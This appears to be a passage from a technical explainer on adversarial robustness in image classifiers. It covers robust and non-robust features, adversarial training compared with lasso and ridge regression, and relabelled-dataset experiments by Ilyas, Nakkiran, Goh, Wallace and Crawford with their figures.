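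Both behaviours are familiar from regression, which predicts a number. Lasso regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets some weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them but usually doesn't make any of them zero.

With a squared error, the worst-case loss on one example is $(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. For an l-infinity attacker, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, as in lasso, and *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) notes that the two objectives are similar. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, predicting how far the disease would progress from ten measurements such as age, body mass index and blood pressure. As they varied the budget, the weights from l-infinity training followed almost the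 same paths as those from lasso, including the points where weights reached zero. Training against l2 attacks closely resembled ridge regression.

The match with lasso is exact only when the inputs average zero, the outputs can't be negative, and the weights are small enough. When the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the match holds approximately without the other conditions.

Adversarial training sets all weights to zero once the budget is large enough, but ridge regression doesn't, however large the penalty. If the outputs are +1 and −1, this threshold is $\|m\|$ in the attacker's norm, with $m$ computed from the training data, which matches the result for the simple loss above.

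At small budgets, adversarial training differs from lasso and ridge when there are more weights than training examples and many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training then gives the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm at every budget up to a threshold, so raising the budget within that range removes no further features. Lasso and ridge only approach their own minimum-norm solutions as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

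### What dropping features costs

Dropping non-robust features can make a classifier much less accurate. *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the paper on the artificial task, proves this for the case where the first number equals the label 70% of the time instead of 95%. The $d$ weak numbers are each shifted by $\eta$ towards the label, and their average is again right more than 99% of the time if $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt d$.

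They prove that a classifier with an error rate of $e$ on unattacked inputs has a robust accuracy of at most $\tfrac{7}{3}e$ against an l-infinity attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. A classifier that is right on 99% of unattacked inputs is therefore right on at most about 2.3% of attacked ones. The bound holds for every classifier, linear or not, even with unlimited training data.

As in the theorem of Tramèr and Boneh, the l-infinity attacker makes the weak numbers look like those of the other class, here by shifting them by $2\eta$, and leaves the first number unchanged. An attacked input whose first number is right then looks just like an unattacked input of the other class whose first number is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it can be right on at most one of them. The first kind makes up 70% of attacked inputs, but the second makes up only 30% of unattacked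 inputs. Accepting errors on the second kind therefore gains at most 7/3 as many correct answers under attack.

A classifier that uses only the first number reaches the bound, since it is 70% accurate both with and without an attack. If the first number is right 95% of the time, the same argument gives a factor of 95/5, or 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy could be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs.

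The bound applies only to budgets at least twice the critical budget of the weak numbers. In the earlier example, with 10,000 weak numbers and a critical budget of 0.03, the budget must be at least 0.06, and the bound can fail below that. At 0.01, averaging the weak numbers gives the right label for 99.9% of unattacked inputs and 97.7% of attacked ones. A conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore requires a large enough budget as well as weak features.

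Tsipras and colleagues also prove which features training selects on this task, using a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a ridge penalty, and a shift $\eta$ of at least $4/\sqrt d$. After standard training, the classifier is right on more than 99% of unattacked inputs and less than 1% of inputs attacked with a budget of $2\eta$. After adversarial training, every weak number has a weight of exactly zero. This follows from the penalty form of the adversarial loss. A positive weight $w_i$ on a weak number raises the average margin by $\eta w_i$, but the attack lowers it by $\epsilon w_i$ and the weight adds noise, so the weight can't lower the loss once $\epsilon$ reaches $\eta$. They state the result for budgets above $2\eta$, but this reasoning already works at the critical budget.

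The penalty removes the first number too once the budget exceeds 0.4, which is the number's average product with the label (0.7 − 0.3). The loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that the weights have length 1. A classifier that used only the first number would still be right on 70% of attacked inputs at any budget below 1, because the attacker could not change the number's sign. Accuracy depends only on whether the sign changes, whereas the hinge loss and robust usefulness depend on how far the attack moves the value.

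Tsipras and colleagues found a similar cutoff in real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of digits. They used an l-infinity budget of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a certain level, and the sum of its absolute weights was 13.69, compared with 41.08 after standard training. Its accuracy on the training images was 94% without an attack and 76% under attack. The standard classifier scored 98% and 14%. (The published test figures contain an error, because they put the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy higher under attack than without one.)

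The standard classifier even gave weight to pixels in the background. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this comes from chance, because in a sample of $N$ images a useless pixel's correlation with the label is typically about $1/\sqrt N$, and standard training uses it. Training against an l-infinity budget larger than these chance differences removes these useless features along with the weak useful ones. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave similar results to adversarial training, so for this task most of the benefit seems to come from choosing which pixels to use.

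### Lower weights for directions with little noise

The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues accounts for how noisy each colour value is, which the negative-margin loss does not. In this model, pictures of class $y$ have mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and training chooses $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to make the data most probable. The classifier then predicts the sign of $x\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the noise in each coordinate is independent, the weight on a coordinate is its mean divided by its variance.

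Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues gives a formula for the damage from the mismatch between the l2 norm and this classifier's own measure of change, the Mahalanobis distance, which is relative to the noise. Instead of limiting the size of the change, they make the attacker pay for it at a price $C$ (for the squared length, in the proof). If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance in direction $i$, the attack raises the average loss, up to a constant factor, by

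$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

The penalty $C$ must be large enough that $C\sigma_i^2$ exceeds 1 in every direction. With a penalty of 200 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the attack increases the loss by 3.01, nearly all of it from the direction with the smaller variance. With two equal variances that have the same total, the increase is only 0.04. The loss in this theorem measures how improbable the attacked picture is for its true class, which is related to misclassification but not the same as it.

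Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training learns in this model. The mean stays correct, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. The formula adds variance in every direction, and the addition makes the most difference where there was little noise to begin with.

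At $1/\lambda=0.1$, true variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.137. The weight on the first coordinate falls by 16%, and the weight on the second falls by a factor of about 14. If the coordinates have means of 0.5 and 0.05, the classifier's l2 critical budget rises from just under 0.1 to 0.41, and its accuracy on unattacked pictures falls from 76% to 71%. The second coordinate has a critical budget of only 0.05, so it is non-robust at any larger budget, but its weight never reaches zero.

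As $1/\lambda$ grows further, the weights approach the same proportions as the means, as they also do under the negative-margin loss with an l2 budget. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result that, for the worst possible choice of means, adversarial training aligns the weights better with the difference between the classes than standard training does.

Theorem 2 holds only for budgets below some small threshold, which Ilyas and colleagues don't calculate exactly. For the variances in the example, their argument covers budgets of at most 0.1, but $1/\lambda=0.1$ corresponds to a budget of about 0.29, so the example illustrates the formula but isn't covered by the proof. At a budget of about 0.1, the formula lowers the second weight only about fourfold.

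The theorem also describes a relaxed attack, in which the attacker picks one scaling factor for each coordinate and applies it to every picture. The budget limits the average squared length of the changes, not the length of each one. The relaxed attack approaches the real one only as the number of dimensions grows. Since the scaling treats each coordinate separately, the derivation fits data with a diagonal covariance.

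Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Standard training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds a robust one. The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved is therefore a property of their task, where the only feature that remains useful under attack is wrong 30% of the time.

### Neural networks

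Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study a neural network on data where an accurate and robust solution exists. Earlier researchers had shown that, for two Gaussian clouds and an l2 attacker, standard and adversarial training lead a linear classifier to weights in the same direction. Li and Li point out that this result cannot explain why the two methods produce such different neural networks.

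Each artificial picture consists of patches. A few contain a strong pattern that belongs to the class, as a cat's ears might, and many contain a weak pattern that also belongs to the class but is no larger than the noise. The l-infinity budget is large enough to overturn the weak pattern but not the strong one. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses. The network can fit the data with filters for either pattern, but only filters for the strong pattern resist attacks.

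Training begins with small random filters, whose response to a pattern grows roughly with the cube of the pattern's strength. In one simulation, each picture has one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1. The strong pattern contributes $2^3=8$ to the speed of learning and the weak pattern contributes $15\times 1^3=15$, so the filters learn the weak pattern faster. Once the weak pattern is enough to classify the training pictures, the loss is close to zero and learning almost stops. Li and Li prove that standard training ends in this state, with nearly perfect accuracy on unattacked pictures and almost none under attack.

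Adversarial training starts in the same way. The attack is a single step whose size depends on the network's sensitivity, so it is weak while the filters are small. As the filters learn the weak pattern, the attack becomes stronger, until it cancels that pattern completely and the filters stop learning it. The attack can remove only part of the strong pattern, so the filters keep learning that one until it dominates. In the simulation, with a budget of 1.2, this switch came after about 150 rounds of training. Until then, the network classified unattacked pictures perfectly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

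The filters keep what they learned of the weak pattern. In the simplified calculation behind the proof, the cancelled pattern no longer affects the training step, so training does not reduce its weight. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, l-infinity training sets the weights on the weak features to exactly zero.

Li and Li also tracked larger networks during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They tested the networks on pictures rebuilt to contain mainly the features of either a standard or an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training improved performance on pictures made with the adversarially trained network and limited it on pictures made with the standard one. These results agree with the theory, but Li and Li classified features as robust or non-robust by the type of network they came from and did not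 measure each feature's robustness.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks or to attacks with several steps. It also assumes that the two patterns differ greatly in strength, so it can't show whether features in photographs differ that much. Later theory has used similar settings. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes patch-structured data as the usual basis for this line of work, and cites two 2025 studies by Li and Li that apply it to adversarial training. One examines how networks learn robust features, and the other examines how memorising training data leads to poor robustness on new data. The 2026 paper also analyses networks that learn from a robust teacher network, and explains why a very robust teacher can fail to make its student robust.

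A small nonlinear network can drop features even under an l2 budget. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* describes a network trained to compress 100 input numbers into 20 and then reconstruct them. Thirty of the numbers were strong, with an amplitude of 6, and the other 70 were weak, with an amplitude of 0.2. The l2 budget was one tenth of the average length of an input vector, or roughly 1. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak numbers at all four tested levels of sparsity (how often the numbers are zero). Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

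The contrast with the linear l2 case shows that the norm alone doesn't decide the outcome once a network has limited capacity and a nonlinear step. But the experiment doesn't establish that the weak numbers disappeared because they were fragile. Leaving out a strong number can add up to 36 to the squared error, and leaving out a weak one at most 0.04, so a network that has to drop some inputs would add the least error by dropping the weak ones. The task also has no class labels, so usefulness as Ilyas and colleagues define it doesn't apply.

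## Experiments with rebuilt training sets

Nobody can list all the features a deep network finds in photographs, so nobody can delete the non-robust ones by hand. Ilyas and colleagues instead rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only certain features still predicted the label. They then applied standard training and tested the classifiers on ordinary pictures.

The experiments used four training sets built from CIFAR-10 and four from Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. In the robust and non-robust sets, each picture produces nearly the same features in a trained network as another picture does. In the other two sets, each picture has a small adversarial perturbation and a new label. The networks were ResNet-50s, a common design. The l2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet.

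### Imitating a network's features

To build the robust set, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially. Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers that enter its last layer when its input is the picture $x$. They then went through the training pictures, and for each picture $x$ with label $y$ they took three steps:

1. They drew a second training picture at random, regardless of its class.
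2. They altered this second picture by gradient descent to bring its last-layer numbers close to those of $x$, which means minimising $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$ over the altered picture $x_r$. On CIFAR-10 they took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with no limit on the total change.
3. They put $x_r$ into the new set with the label $y$.

Suppose $x$ shows a dog and the second picture shows a ship. The ship's features have no correlation with the label "dog", because the second picture was drawn without regard to the label. The alteration adds the features that the robust network uses to recognise the dog. If it changes no other features, only the features that the robust network uses predict the label in the new set. Ilyas and colleagues assume this condition holds, because they could not access the other features to check them.

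They built the non-robust set in the same way, but from a network with standard training. The pictures in this set still look mostly like the randomly drawn ones, so most of the labels would look wrong to a person. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Training | No attack | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
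| Adversarial, ordinary pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a moderately robust classifier from the robust set and a very fragile one from ordinary pictures. The training method was the same, so the difference must come from the pictures. The rebuilt pictures don't simply encode the weights of the original network, because classifiers with other designs gave the same results. Ilyas and colleagues also tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps, which lowered the accuracy at a budget of 0.25 by no more than 2%. However, robust accuracy depends on the attack, and Ang Li and colleagues (2023) re-tested robust sets with AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks.

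When the budget doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the classifier trained on the robust set loses more than half of its robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained network that supplied the features loses only about a seventh. The classifier trained on the robust set gets 15% of all test pictures wrong without an attack. Attacks of at most 0.25 make it misclassify another 37%, and raising the budget to 0.5 adds a further 26%, which leaves 22% classified correctly. For the adversarially trained network, the last three figures are 8%, 12% and 71%.

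A classifier trained on the robust set is moderately robust, with respectable accuracy at one budget and poor accuracy at twice that budget. We can't infer from this drop how the critical budgets of the features are distributed, because pictures differ in how strongly they show a feature. Even a classifier with a single feature would fail on some pictures at a small budget and on others only at a larger one.

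Ilyas and colleagues also examined where the classifier lost robustness. At a budget of 0.25, it was right on 77.3% of the robust set's training pictures, 62.5% of new pictures rebuilt the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test pictures. About half of the drop therefore comes from poor generalisation to new pictures, and the other half from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures.

The results also depend on the starting image. When the researchers started from random noise instead of another photograph, training on the robust set gave a slightly more robust classifier (29.4% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5), but training on the non-robust set gave a lower accuracy of 45.6% without an attack. The researchers suspect that images a standard network builds from noise are too unlike ordinary photographs.

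### Attacked pictures with new labels

Ilyas and colleagues built the remaining two sets by attacking a standard network. For each training picture, they chose a target class $t$ and searched within the budget for the change that most increased the network's confidence in $t$. They then labelled the altered picture $t$. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label, such as a cat labelled "deer".

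In the random set, $t$ is drawn at random for each picture. In the fixed-shift set, $t is always the class that follows the picture's original class in the list, so every cat gets the label "deer" and every deer gets the label "dog". New classifiers trained on these sets reached the following accuracies on ordinary test pictures with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
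|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The figures for Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it combines are dogs. If its test set keeps those proportions, a classifier that recognised every dog and nothing else would score 58%.

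Ilyas and colleagues also tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images for the same ten classes, to check that the results didn't depend on one test set. Classifiers trained on the random set reached 55% accuracy, and those trained on the fixed-shift set reached 44%.

Medical images give similar results. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* describes the experiment with random labels on five collections, using an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The new classifiers' accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%). They had almost no robust accuracy at the same budget. They also did much worse on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, and in most collections were only slightly better than guessing on them.

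The experiments are also relevant to transfer, the tendency of an attack computed for one network to fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-shift set made with ResNet-50. Attacks computed for ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that learned more from that set. We would expect this if networks are open to the same attacks because they have learned the same non-robust features, although five designs is a small sample.

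### Why the fixed shift is the stronger test

A classifier can still learn from robust features when the new labels are random. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can't change its sign, so the feature is very robust. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label, which creates a small correlation. A new classifier can learn this correlation and use it on ordinary pictures, where the feature is highly predictive.

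With two classes, a fixed shift swaps the labels, so $t=-y$. If the attack is the worst one for a feature $f$, its average product with the new label is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[t\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

This is the feature's robust usefulness with the sign reversed, so it is positive for non-robust features and negative for robust ones. The two ways of relabelling give very different results in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues with a budget of 0.06.

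| Feature | Average product with new label, random labels | Average product with new label, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| First number (robust) | 0.06 | −0.84 |
| Average of the 10,000 weak numbers (non-robust) | 1.90 | 0.95 |

A value can exceed 1 because the attack pushes the feature beyond its usual range. Both features indicate the correct class when the labels are random. With swapped labels, a classifier that relies on the first number learns to predict the wrong class, and only the non-robust average still leads it to the correct one.

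An attack within the budget can show that a useful feature is non-robust at that budget, even if another attack would be worse for that feature. If the feature's average product with the swapped label is positive after the attack, its average product with the true label is negative, and the worst attack would make it at least as low. With ten classes the argument is less exact, because a feature can confuse some classes and separate others.

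The fixed shift also makes the two kinds of feature predict different labels on ordinary pictures. In the training set, each picture of a cat is perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer". A classifier can fit these labels by learning that things that look like cats are "deer", or by learning that the faint pattern for a class indicates that class. An ordinary picture of a cat has both the look and the faint pattern of a cat, so the first rule gives "deer" and the second gives "cat".

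Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers against both the true labels and the shifted ones to measure which rule the classifiers had learned. They also repeated the whole procedure with attacks on an adversarially trained network.

| Network attacked to build the fixed-shift set | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

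New classifiers mostly followed the faint patterns when the attacks came from the standard network, even though the visible content predicted the training labels perfectly well. When the attacks came from the robust network, the new classifiers learned the shifted labels instead. An attack of size 0.5 rarely changes the robust network's prediction, so it rarely adds a strong pattern for the new class, and the visible content remains the best predictor of the label.

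With random labels, attacks on the robust network still gave 25.2% accuracy. This is well above chance, as the loophole would lead us to expect if the attacks moved robust features slightly towards each new label.

### Leaked robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tried to measure how much the loophole contributes. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten weighted sums, one per class, as features. Because these features are linear, he could prove they were robust at an l2 budget of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the attacked pictures using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary pictures.

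With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5%. Goh concludes that robust features can explain at least 23.5 points "out of 88%". The 88% matches the 87.9% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues report for Restricted ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the final version of their paper reports 63.3%, so Goh may have compared figures for two different datasets.

His figure shows that enough robust information leaks into the random set to reach 23.5% accuracy, but not that a deep network trained on that set gets 23.5 points of its accuracy from robust features, because the network can use every feature and may rely more on others. Guessing gives 10%, so not all of the 23.5% is evidence of leakage. But nonlinear robust features might leak more, which is why he calls the bound weak.

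Goh certified his features as robust at a budget of 0.25, but the attacks used to build the training set had a budget of 0.5. A feature with a critical budget of 0.3 would count as robust in his test but as non-robust at the attack budget, so some of what he calls leakage might be the effect that Ilyas and colleagues claim.

With the fixed shift, his classifier reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, because robust features pointed to the shifted class, as they should. He accepts that non-robust features probably account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues agree that leakage is a valid concern for random labels and say it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-shift set.

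### Attacks that teach nothing

An attack can also succeed by exploiting a quirk of one particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks of this kind on purpose. He trained one network $f$ as the target and ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ of the same design from different random starting weights. For a picture of class $y$ and a target class $t$, his attack lowers the sum

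$$L\big(f,x+\delta,t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i,x+\delta,y\big)$$

where $L(f,x,t)$ is the loss of network $f$ on picture $x$ when the label is $t$. The first term pulls the target network towards the wrong class. The second keeps the other ten on the right one.

He first compared how often these attacks and ordinary ones made a freshly trained network choose the target class. He then built a fixed-shift set with each kind of attack and compared what a new classifier learned from it. His l-infinity budget was 8/255, and his l2 budget was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues.

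| Attack | Success on target network | Success on a fresh network | Learned accuracy, true labels | Learned accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the target network almost every time but almost never fooled other networks. Classifiers trained on the attacked images learned the shifted labels and nothing about the true ones. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples exploit useful features of the data, while others are "bugs", or flaws specific to a single network. He also concludes that the usual attack method tends to find examples that exploit useful features.

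The fixed shift is a hard test for such attacks because a classifier can always learn the shifted labels from the visible content instead. Low accuracy on the true labels might only mean that the classifier did this. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ruled this out by also building a set of Nakkiran's attacks with random labels. New classifiers trained on this set reached 11.3% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, whereas those trained on ordinary attacks with random labels reached 62.0%. Nakkiran's attacks therefore carry almost nothing that a new network can use to recognise the target class.

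Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, removing every blind spot from a network will not make it robust. They add that the new attacks fit their account of transfer, because attacks that don't fool other networks also fail as training data for them.

That is a fair reply on whether useful non-robust features exist, but their further claim that classifiers prefer those features to robust ones is less secure. In their experiment, accuracy was higher on the true labels (43.7%) than on the shifted labels (16.2%). Nakkiran used ordinary l-infinity attacks and found the opposite, with 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. His networks, norm and number of attack steps all differed from theirs, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters, but the preference depends on the details of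 the attack.

Nakkiran also describes a small task in which a fragile classifier arises although the data contain no fragile pattern. Each picture is all black (pixel value −1) or all white (1), with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can separate black from white even when an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

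This example shows a problem with the formal definition. The final network's output predicts the label on unchanged pictures and can be overturned by an attacker, so it meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Nakkiran objects that the definition is vacuous, since every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on the data and different values just outside it. The relabelling experiments use a narrower idea, in which a new network must also be able to learn the feature from attacked pictures. This excludes the counterparts and the mixtures that Goh built.

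Nakkiran points out that the fixed-shift result implies an attacker could corrupt a classifier by altering its training pictures. Suppose someone adds the faint pattern for "deer" to every cat in a training set, the pattern for "dog" to every deer, and so on, but leaves the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures learns that the deer pattern means "cat", and will label ordinary deer as cats. Nakkiran calculates from Ilyas and colleagues' figures that an attacker who can change each CIFAR-10 training picture by 0.5 in l2 could make a classifier give the shifted class 43.7% of the time.

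### Learning from another network's mistakes

A classifier can learn from wrong labels on unaltered pictures. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test pictures. He then used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test pictures.

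He then used pictures from a different task. A network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy labelled photographs of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

Wallace explains both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one by training on its outputs. The labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about what that network has learned. On this view, the attacks in the relabelling experiments are just one way of collecting a network's mistakes.

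Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. Networks of different designs can learn from the same relabelled set, so what passes from the old network to the new one must be features, as they had claimed, and not the weights themselves. In Wallace's first experiment, for instance, the old network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a meadow "frog". The new network would learn the same association, which often holds in test pictures.

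Green backgrounds are probably a robust feature, though. Wallace's experiments therefore show that mistakes can pass on useful features, but they don't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. The fixed-shift set does so at least partly, because its visible content points to the wrong class.

Nakkiran's attacks are hard to explain with a simple distillation account. Each of his pictures has the label that the target network gives it, just as in the sets of Ilyas and colleagues, yet a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify as the target network does. For that to happen, the pictures must also contain something that other networks readily learn.

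A linear example shows how an attack can contain it. Start a linear classifier with all weights at zero and train it by gradient descent on pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$. Each step adds pictures of class +1 to the weights and subtracts pictures of class −1, so the final weights are

$$w=\sum_i c_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

with no $c_i$ below zero. The strongest l2 attack towards a class $t$ is $\delta=\epsilon\,t\,w/\|w\|$, which is a faint copy of this weighted sum of training pictures. Now train a second linear classifier on the attacked pictures with random labels, using the negative margin as the loss. Its weights point along the average of $t(x+\delta)$, and since $t^2=1$, this is

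$$\text{average of } t\,x\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The first part shrinks as the number of pictures grows, because the labels are random. A CIFAR-10 picture is at a distance of roughly 14 from the average picture, so with 50,000 pictures the first part has a length of about $14/\sqrt{50{,}000}=0.06$. The second part has a length of 0.5 at the usual budget, so the second classifier ends up close to the first, even though its labels are unrelated to what the pictures show.

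Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove results of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. Even attacks on a few pixels can contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn from, and a network trained on attacked pictures draws nearly the same boundary between classes as one trained on ordinary pictures, except in certain regions. The proof assumes that the training pictures are mutually orthogonal, which photographs are not, so it explains how such learning is possible but does not predict figures like 63.3% or 43.7%.

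### Measuring which attacks use shared features

Nakkiran's attacks and ordinary attacks are two extremes, and an attack on a given picture might exploit both a useful feature and a blind spot. Crawford and colleagues devised a measure to place each adversarial example between these extremes. They trained four more networks of the same design as the attacked one, from different random starting weights, and averaged their predicted class probabilities. They then measured how far the attack moved this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

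To put the result on a common scale, they divide it by the typical distance between the predictions for two unattacked pictures, one from the original class and one from the class the attack aims at:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{\text{distance between predictions before and after the attack}}{\text{typical distance between pictures of the two classes}}$$

A value near 1 means the four other networks assign the attacked picture to a different class. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack changed features of the data. A value near 0 means the attack fooled only the network it was computed for, and they call such examples adversarial bugs.

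They supported this reading with a separate test. They had trained their networks on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures, so any feature the networks rely on should survive such changes. When they applied the same changes to pictures with ordinary attacks at an l-infinity budget of 16/255, the attacked network still gave the target class 95.1% of the time. With Nakkiran's attacks, it gave the target class only 3.9% of the time and returned to the true class 85.7% of the time.

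Crawford and colleagues then varied the l-infinity budget and measured every successful attack on the CIFAR-10 test images. The table lists robust accuracy, then the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1. A dash means they did not report that share for that budget.

| Budget | Standard training | Adversarial training at 8/255 | Standard training on a robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5%, share 64.3% | – | – |
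| 3/255 | 3.7%, share 39.6% | – | 42.2%, share 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7%, share 14.5% | 78.8%, share 42.8% | 9.3%, share 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.7%, share 0.2% | 61.6%, share 36.6% | 2.0%, share 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 14.2%, share 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | 1.4%, share 3.5% | – |

With a perturbation budget of 1/255, most successful attacks on the standard network were bugs, but at 8/255 almost none were. On the adversarially trained network, bugs became rare only at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a blind spot often takes a smaller change than altering a non-robust feature, and that attacks alter features instead once the budget is large enough.

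Blind spots may remain at larger budgets even though the shares fall. The attack keeps lowering the loss after the network's prediction has changed, so a larger budget may let it alter other features in a picture even when a tiny change was enough to flip the prediction. The measure describes what a particular attack did, and a different attack on the same picture can give a different value.

Another experiment suggests that the two weaknesses have different causes. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low even after small changes to its weights. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. Crawford and colleagues also estimated the smallest attack that alters features, by computing attacks on the four other networks and checking when those attacks fooled the network under study. The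 average size was 0.013 in l-infinity (about 3/255) with either standard training or sharpness-aware minimisation, and 0.051 (about 13/255) after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimisation seems to remove blind spots without making the learned features more robust, whereas adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack.

The measure also gives an explanation for why classifiers trained on robust sets are weak against attacks. In the l-infinity experiments of Crawford and colleagues, such a classifier had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks at 8/255 had a value below 0.1, so most of them altered features that the other networks trained on the same robust set also used. This is evidence against the idea that the robust set passes on good features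 but leaves blind spots.

To see what the classifier had learned, Crawford and colleagues used its last-layer numbers to build another training set by the same matching procedure. If the classifier's features had been robust, the new pictures should have looked like the classes they were labelled as, but they looked mostly like the randomly drawn starting pictures, as in a non-robust set. They conclude that robust sets still contain non-robust features and that standard training finds them. A training set doesn't determine which features a network builds from it, so restricting the pictures to what a robust network uses doesn't force a new network to use them in the same way.

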